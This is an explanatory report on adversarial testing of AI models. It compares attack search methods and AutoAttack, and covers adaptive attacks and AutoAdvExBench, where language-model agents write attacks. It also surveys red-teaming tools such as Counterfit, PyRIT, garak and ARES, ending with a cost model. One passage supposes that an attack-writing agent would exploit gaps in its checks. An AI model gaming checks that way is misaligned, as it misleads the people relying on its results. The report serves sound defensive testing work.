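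Because the four parts are separate, researchers can change one and keep the rest. Developers of text attacks had often introduced a new search method together with a new set of permitted word swaps, so a higher success rate could have come from looser rules on swaps. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) held the permitted swaps constant and compared search methods at a range of query budgets.

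A greedy search, which is a beam search with a width of 1, tries every permitted swap for every word in each round. Word importance ranking avoids most of that work by first deleting or masking each word in turn to measure how much the model's score depends on it, then trying swaps for only the most important words.

Suppose a review has 100 words with 20 possible replacements each, and five swaps are enough to fool the model. The table gives the number of queries if no word changes twice.

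| Search | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | 100 + 5 × 20 | 200 |
| Greedy search | (100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96) × 20 | 9,800 |
| Beam search with a width of 8 | 2,000 + 8 × 7,800 | 64,400 |

Yoo and colleagues recommend word importance ranking for long texts or when time is short. Otherwise, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate texts and moves them towards the best ones found so far.

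Neither of those methods was designed for language. URET also used beam search on mortgages and domain names. Even word importance ranking could work on a table, by blanking out one column at a time. A general search can therefore be good enough for text, as long as someone supplies suitable word swaps and constraints. This agrees with the results on executable files, where the transformations probably accounted for most of the gap.

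### Enforcing meaning and grammar

Even attacks designed specifically for text often produce invalid examples. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined the output of two leading attacks that replace words with synonyms. The replacements often changed the text's meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors.

The researchers then asked people to judge the changed texts and used the answers to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, and between the original and the changed sentence, and tightened the grammar check. The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

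That is a larger drop than HopSkipJump's on the intrusion detector after its invalid columns were corrected. A tailored attack can therefore exaggerate a model's weakness as much as a general one does. The exaggeration may be harder to notice, because a slightly wrong sentence looks more plausible than an impossible value in a table.

The finding also affects the training experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, because TextFooler was one of the two attacks that Morris and colleagues criticised. Some of the protection that models gained from training on its output may have been against sentences whose meaning had changed.

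The stricter limits are also inexact, because similarity scores only approximate a reader's judgement. A high threshold will reject some sentences that a person would accept, so the true rate of valid successes could be somewhat higher than the strict test measures. A tester can report the success rate at two or three thresholds and ask people to read a sample from each. For a spam filter, the strictest threshold may be the wrong one, since spammers don't need good grammar.

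### A fixed test for image defences

Researchers who propose a defence have usually also chosen the attacks that test it, and a weak choice makes the defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, was an attempt to remove that choice for images. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy as its loss
- APGD with DLR
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
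- Square Attack.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the attacks covers several ways a single one can go wrong. The DLR loss still works when a model's scores are very large, and Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can succeed against a model that only hides its gradients.

Croce and Hein applied the test to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Because the settings never change, the results are easier to compare between models than results from attacks that each team tunes.

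A model resists AutoAttack on an image when four particular attacks fail. The number of such images is an upper limit on how many the model can protect, and a stronger attack may lower it. Cinà and colleagues found that none of their 102 implementations reached 100% optimality. This supports running several attacks together, but also suggests that no fixed set is likely to be complete. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

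The test doesn't extend easily to the models in URET's case studies. DLR needs a third-highest logit, so it is undefined for a model with only two classes.

### Attacks written for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular model or defence, which requires different knowledge from tailoring an attack to a type of input. Square Attack, for example, is tailored to images but not to any particular defence.

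A defence called AAA alters the scores that a model returns so that score-based attacks move in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues found that AAA markedly reduced the success of these attacks. A tester who ran only Square Attack, which is score-based, might conclude that the model was robust. But AAA protects only against attacks that use scores, so anyone who knows this can switch to a label-only attack. That switch adapts the attack to the defence without using any knowledge of images.

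Another defence in the same tests, RND, adds random noise to every input. It mainly raised the number of queries attacks needed and didn't greatly reduce their success rate. Adversarial training lowered the success rate but left the number of queries similar. A tester with a small query budget could therefore mistake the delay RND causes for real robustness.

Some general attacks worked well without any adaptation. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models, and two label-only methods based on random search, SFA and RayS, succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence tested. OPT and Sign-OPT, which estimate gradients from labels, often failed on every image. An organisation can run several general attacks before it pays a specialist to write a new one.

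In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. These defences had passed their developers' own tests, even though the developers had tried to use adaptive attacks. The researchers found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

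In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) list papers that broke ten defences in 2017, eight in 2018 and nine in 2022, and count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The real total is probably higher, because researchers rarely regard breaking one defence as enough for a paper.

### Language models that write attacks

*AutoAdvExBench*, whose authors include Tramèr and Carlini, tests whether adaptive attacks can be automated after all. A language-model agent, which can run code and revise its own work, receives a paper describing an image defence and the defence's code. It must then write a program that produces adversarial images. Scoring is automatic because a computer can run the defended model on those images and measure its accuracy.

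To find real defences, Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 diverse defences with public code. They could not get most of that code to run after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are published methods rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

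| Agent | Success on course exercises | Success on real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest on the exercises, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Strongest on real code | 54% | 21% |

The exercises also implement real defences, so the large gap between the columns suggests that much of the difficulty lies in untidy code. The two agents also rank in the opposite order on real code, so an organisation that chose between them by their results on the exercises would have picked the one that did worse there.

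Some defences already had published attacks, which a language model might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agent the attack paper did not make it significantly more successful. They also warn against treating every success as a definitive break, since they may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form.

The figures are probably too low for current agents, because they date from March 2025 and language models have improved considerably since then. An organisation's own code may also be easier to attack than old research code, because it already runs and someone on staff can explain it. But Carlini and colleagues point out that production systems can be far larger than research projects.

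At success rates like these, an agent is more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. A tester can confirm a successful attack in minutes, but when the agent fails, as it did on about four out of five real defences, either the defence may be sound or the attack may be poor. A general framework has the same problem, but its failures can be compared between models because it runs the same search each time.

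Cheap and reliable agents would weaken the case for a general framework, since an organisation could have them write a new attack for every model. This would be easiest for images, where a program can check the size of a change and the model's output. For executable files, someone must also confirm that the altered program still works, and for text, that the meaning is unchanged. An agent rewarded only for changing the model's output would be likely to exploit gaps in those checks, as URET's search does when a tester leaves out a rule.

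## Reports from organisations that test repeatedly

Organisations that test many models rarely publish success rates. They more often explain why they built a tool and how they use it. These accounts are good evidence of what testers find practical, but they seldom include the number of weaknesses a tool found, and almost never the number it missed.

### From individual scripts to one tool

When Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021, it said the tool began as a collection of attack scripts, each written for one AI model. Its developers then turned the scripts into a single tool that could attack many models. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, routinely used Counterfit on AI services in operation. Microsoft was also trying it out on models still in development.

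A hypothetical company that wants to run 10 attacks on each of its 20 models may need up to 200 separate scripts. With a shared tool, it needs 20 model descriptions and 10 attacks, and any new attack becomes available for every compatible model. The tool also logs each attack, so the people who built a model can study how it failed, and a team can rerun a test against an earlier baseline if it keeps the inputs and settings the same.

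Microsoft gives no figures for the number of models tested, the weaknesses found or the time saved. It also doesn't compare Counterfit with the scripts it replaced. A script written for one model can exploit details of that model, much as an adaptive attack does, and a general tool like Counterfit may not exploit all of them.

In the announcement, Matilda Rhode, a cybersecurity researcher at Airbus, welcomed the release and stressed the need to understand "where feature space attacks can be realized in the problem space". Counterfit leaves this to the tester, who must work out which misclassified vectors could come from real inputs.

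Later that year, Microsoft reported that organisations of all sizes had downloaded Counterfit heavily. Downloads show interest, but they don't distinguish a company that tried the tool once from one that tests every month. Microsoft also warned that relying too much on academic adversarial machine learning oversimplifies the problem, because an organisation has to protect its data, suppliers and deployment process as well as the model.

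### A survey of 28 organisations

Microsoft justified Counterfit partly with a survey by its own staff. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, a figure Microsoft repeated when it launched Counterfit.

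The paper's results section gives a different count, 22 of 25, which leaves out three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The count of 25 of 28 probably adds those three to the 22. The share is almost the same either way, at 88% or 89%, but only 22 of the full 28, or 79%, definitely said they lacked tools.

The sample was also unusual. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, none were startups, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. All had relatively mature machine learning projects, so less experienced organisations may have been even worse prepared.

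Kumar and colleagues mention ART and two similar libraries that could already run some of these tests, so a lack of software can't fully explain the answers. Expertise was scarcer than software, with only five of the 28 organisations saying they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six ready to assign staff to it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a 2026 user study, cites interviews with 72 people that also found low awareness, because practitioners put functionality ahead of security.

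These findings support using a framework with ready-made attacks, because an organisation without a specialist can't easily write its own. But such an organisation is the least likely to notice a scrambled image or an impossible table row, so it may be unable to check the framework's results.

Most respondents weren't mainly concerned about evasion either. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. (The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one, so the table contains at least one error.) *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common in practice than other security incidents. An organisation with little money for security may reasonably spend most of it on other threats.

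### Upkeep and the move to PyRIT

A shared tool saves work only as long as someone maintains it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last push of code to Counterfit's repository to 4 October 2023 and lists 24 open bug reports or requests. The index last checked the repository in March 2025, so it would not show later changes.

In April 2026, Microsoft's repository still offered version 1.1.0, with installation steps for Python 3.8. It described support for Windows and macOS as a work in progress and carried no notice that the project had ended. A company that adopts Counterfit should expect to do its own repairs. ART, which supplies many of Counterfit's attacks, has been maintained much more actively, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases. Counterfit's users benefit from those releases only if someone keeps the two tools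 compatible.

Microsoft (2024) announced a second framework, PyRIT, four months after the last recorded push to Counterfit. PyRIT tests generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Like Counterfit, it grew out of one-off scripts, which the red team had started writing in 2022. Microsoft gave three reasons why generative systems needed a different approach:

- Testers have to look for unfair, violent or false content as well as security failures.
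- The same input can produce a different answer each time.
- The systems vary widely in how their developers build them and in the kinds of input and output they handle.

Microsoft said that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI. The timing makes it likely that work on Counterfit slowed because Microsoft shifted its attention to generative AI, though Microsoft did not say so.

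Counterfit could already attack models that take text as input, so the new type of input can't be the whole explanation. The bigger difference is in the output. An attack on a spam filter succeeds when the label changes, which a program can check immediately. A chatbot's answer has no single correct label, so the tester needs a separate way to decide whether it is harmful. A framework can therefore accept many types of input and still be too narrow because it is designed only for classifiers.

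### Dioptra, a platform for experiments

Governments have also built shared test platforms. Dioptra, from NIST, runs and records experiments on AI models. A tester combines a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence in a configuration file, and Dioptra saves a copy of everything the experiment used so that others can repeat it.

NIST's *Motivation* page explains that the number of possible test combinations grows too quickly to manage by hand. A hypothetical study with 10 attacks, 5 defences, 4 models and 3 datasets would need 600 experiments to cover every combination. Dioptra, NIST's open source testing platform, makes those experiments easier to organise and repeat, but the attacks still have to suit the input. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers, though users could adapt it to other tasks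 such as speech recognition.

Dioptra has reached version 1.1.0. On its *Dioptra* page, NIST "envisions" that developers will use the tool during development, buyers before a purchase and auditors during compliance checks. In its annual report for the 2025 fiscal year, NIST (2026) says it continued to develop and improve Dioptra, but names no outside organisation that uses it.

### Armory and the defence department's tools

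DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a test platform called Armory through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. The GARD team hoped that a common set of techniques would work for many kinds of AI model, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Armory uses ART's attacks and gives all attacks and defences a common structure, so researchers can swap one for another without rewriting the experiment.

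The original version of Armory is no longer under development. Its last push was on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, whose *armory-testbed* page reproduces a notice restricting this version to GARD's own researchers. The version for everyone else is its successor, armory-library, which had its last recorded push on 14 July 2025.

The successor also receives money from the defence department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that supplies tools for testing military AI. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* page describes a focus on evasion attacks, with image classification and object detection as example tasks. It records 73 code changes in a year, all by three people, and 61 downloads in a month from Python's main package index. The download count is small, but it excludes copies obtained from GitHub or an internal server.

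Its list of required software allows only version 1.15.1 of ART. ART has had 12 releases since then. Fixing the version makes old experiments easier to repeat, but it also excludes later corrections and new attacks. A team that wants both has to update ART, rerun some old tests and check whether the results have changed.

JATIC's other tool based on ART is HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM developed it with the defence department for uses such as drones and surveillance, according to a web page on a conference talk, *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a selection of ART's methods. HEART adds user guides, a simple graphical interface, records of how each assessment was done, and a common interface for working with other JATIC tools.

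HEART's developers started with a broad library, ART, and narrowed it. ART's wide range of attacks was useful for building the tool, but people testing a drone's image recognition need a small set of suitable attacks and instructions for using them. The defence department got a more specialised tool without having to write every attack again.

Public documents don't show how well any of these platforms work in regular use. They describe funding, features and intended users, but give no count of weaknesses found in deployed systems. The military has good reason to keep such results secret, so their absence doesn't mean that nobody uses the tools. Even ART had no use cases listed on the OECD's *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page in July 2025, although that may only mean that nobody had submitted one.

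### How tools for generative models divide the work

PyRIT, garak and IBM's AI Robustness Evaluation System (ARES) all separate the system under test, the attack and the method of judging the answer. The table shows which part of each tool handles each of these.

| Job | PyRIT | garak | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system | Target | Generator | Connector |
| Choose what to test for | Dataset | Probe | Goal |
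| Decide how to attack | Attack strategy | Probe, sometimes with a "buff" that alters the prompt | Strategy |
| Judge the answer | Scoring engine | Detector | Evaluation |

PyRIT stores conversations in its memory for later analysis. It can send a single prompt or hold a longer conversation in which each new message depends on the score of the last answer. In garak, a component called the harness chooses which probes to run and passes the answers to the right detectors (*garak*, 2024).

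*AI Robustness Evaluation System* (Nedoshivina, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes ARES as a way to plug in attacks, evaluators and safety filters from different sources. Its plug-ins include garak and PyRIT, so it relates to those tools much as Counterfit relates to ART. A change in garak or PyRIT could break the connection.

The separation lets a tester change the scoring without changing the attack, which matters because the choice of scoring can alter the result as much as the choice of attack. The introductory example for ARES looks for words that indicate a refusal, so it may count an attack as successful when the model gives a harmless answer that contains none of those words. ARES also lets testers use another language model as the judge, but that model can make mistakes too. Reading a sample of the answers is the simplest way to catch such errors.

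Another reason to automate is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and sixty have a 95% chance. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise says that testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a failure is. It also reports that PyRIT helped Microsoft's red team move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support.

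PyRIT can save a lot of time. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft used it to generate several thousand prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks. But Microsoft built PyRIT, and its comparison was with manual work rather than with a tool tailored to the same system. Other organisations' reports are hard to compare with Microsoft's because red-teaming practices vary widely and have few established standards, according to *AI Red-Teaming Design* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

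None of these tools can readily replace the older frameworks. PyRIT is designed for generative systems and initially accepted only text, though other types of input could be added. garak tests dialog systems, with or without a language model. IBM's *FAQ* says that ARES can connect to custom web services, so a bank could probably give it the address of a loan model. The bank would then have to write the goals, the permitted changes to an application and the test for success, which is most of the work. An organisation that uses both chatbots and loan models will probably need two frameworks, even if it combines their results in one report.

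### The cost of one framework or several tools

The financial case for a general framework is that an organisation sets it up once and then adapts it to each model at a low cost. With tailored attacks, it needs a separate tool for each type of input. Let M be the number of models, K the number of input types, N the number of tests per model and Y the number of years. The total costs are

General framework = S + M(a + Nr) + Yu

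Tailored tools = Kt + M(b + Nq) + YKv

The table explains the other letters and gives each one an invented value in working days.

| Cost | General framework | Tailored tools |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set-up | S = 40 | t = 25 per input type |
| Connecting each model | a = 3 | b = 1 |
| Running one test | r = 0.5 | q = 0.5 |
| Upkeep per year | u = 10 | v = 5 per tool |

Suppose a company tests 12 models four times a year for three years, so N is 12. The general framework takes 40 + 12 × 9 + 30 = 178 days. The tailored tools take 84 + 40K days, where K is the number of types of input. That is 164 days for two types, 14 fewer than the general framework, and 204 days for three, 26 more. The two approaches take equal time at K = 94 / 40, or about 2.4 types of input.

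In this example, adding more models of the same types makes the general framework less attractive, because each model takes three days to connect to it, compared with one day for a tailored attack. With 40 models, the break-even point rises to 3.75 types. If both options took the same time to connect and test a model, the number of models would not affect the comparison. A company with forty similar loan models may therefore do best with one good attack for tables, while a company with twelve very different models has more to gain from a general framework.

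The formula for the general framework is also too generous, because it leaves out the work of writing transformations and constraints for each type of input. If that takes w days per type, the break-even point becomes

K = 94 / (40 − w)

At 10 days per type, the company needs at least four types of input before the general framework takes less work. At 25 days, it needs at least seven. At 40 days or more, the framework never takes less work, however many types there are. For text, existing word swaps may keep w low, but for an unfamiliar file format, w could be almost as large as the time needed to build a tailored attack. Existing tailored attacks, or cheap and reliable agents that write new ones, would lower t and also favour the tailored tools.

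Upkeep can also change the answer. If the framework's developers stop maintaining it and the company has to spend 30 days a year on repairs instead of 10, the framework takes 60 more days of work over three years. The break-even point then rises from 2.4 to 3.85 types of input, even if new types need no extra work.

The formulas also leave out the harm from weaknesses that the framework misses, which amounts to treating the probability of that harm as zero. Nobody can measure this probability precisely, but suppose that each model has a 2% chance over the three years of suffering an attack that tailored tests would have prevented, and that each such attack does harm equivalent to losing 200 working days. The expected loss for 12 models is then 12 × 0.02 × 200 = 48 days, which is more than the 26 days that the company saved with three types of input.

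### A broad scan followed by tailored attacks

An organisation can use both approaches by scanning all its models with a general framework and saving tailored attacks for the most important ones. One way to organise this is as follows:

1. List the models, the harm that a wrong answer could cause, and which parts of the input an outsider can change.
2. Run the general framework on every model, after checking that the set-up works. Record the success rate and the share of valid results.
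3. Choose models for tailored attacks. These should include the ones that could cause the most harm, whatever the scan found, as well as any with surprising results.
4. Also pick a few models at random from those with clean scans.
5. Run the tailored attacks and record any weaknesses that the scan missed. Where possible, add the changes that worked to the general framework for the next scan.

Microsoft describes a similar process for generative AI, in which PyRIT flags areas of possible risk and a security professional then explores them. Microsoft also says automation doesn't replace manual testing, which is often needed to find blind spots. Testers who look only where the tool found problems won't discover the ones it tends to miss.

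The main objection to this procedure is that a manager who sees no successful attacks in the scan may decide that further testing is a waste of money, especially if the specialist charges by the day. Suppose that 20 of an organisation's 100 models have a serious weakness and that the scan never raises a false alarm. The table compares a scan that finds 60% of the weak models with one that finds only 10%.

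| | Scan finds 60% | Scan finds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models found | 12 | 2 |
| Models with a clean scan | 88 | 98 |
| Weak models among those | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a model with a clean scan is weak | 9% | 18% |

A clean result from the better scan cuts a model's estimated risk by about half, while one from the poorer scan cuts it only from 20% to 18% and so provides almost no evidence of safety. An organisation might get the better kind of scan on image models and the poorer kind on executable files, with both results under the same heading in the same report.

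The random sample in the fourth step helps to tell the two apart. If the organisation uses the better scan, picks 10 of the 88 models with clean results and attacks them with tailored tools that find every weakness, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the eight weak models. Finding none would still leave considerable doubt, because that happens more than a third of the time. But the results accumulate over repeated rounds, and an organisation that records them separately for each type of input will gradually learn for which types it can rely on its scan.
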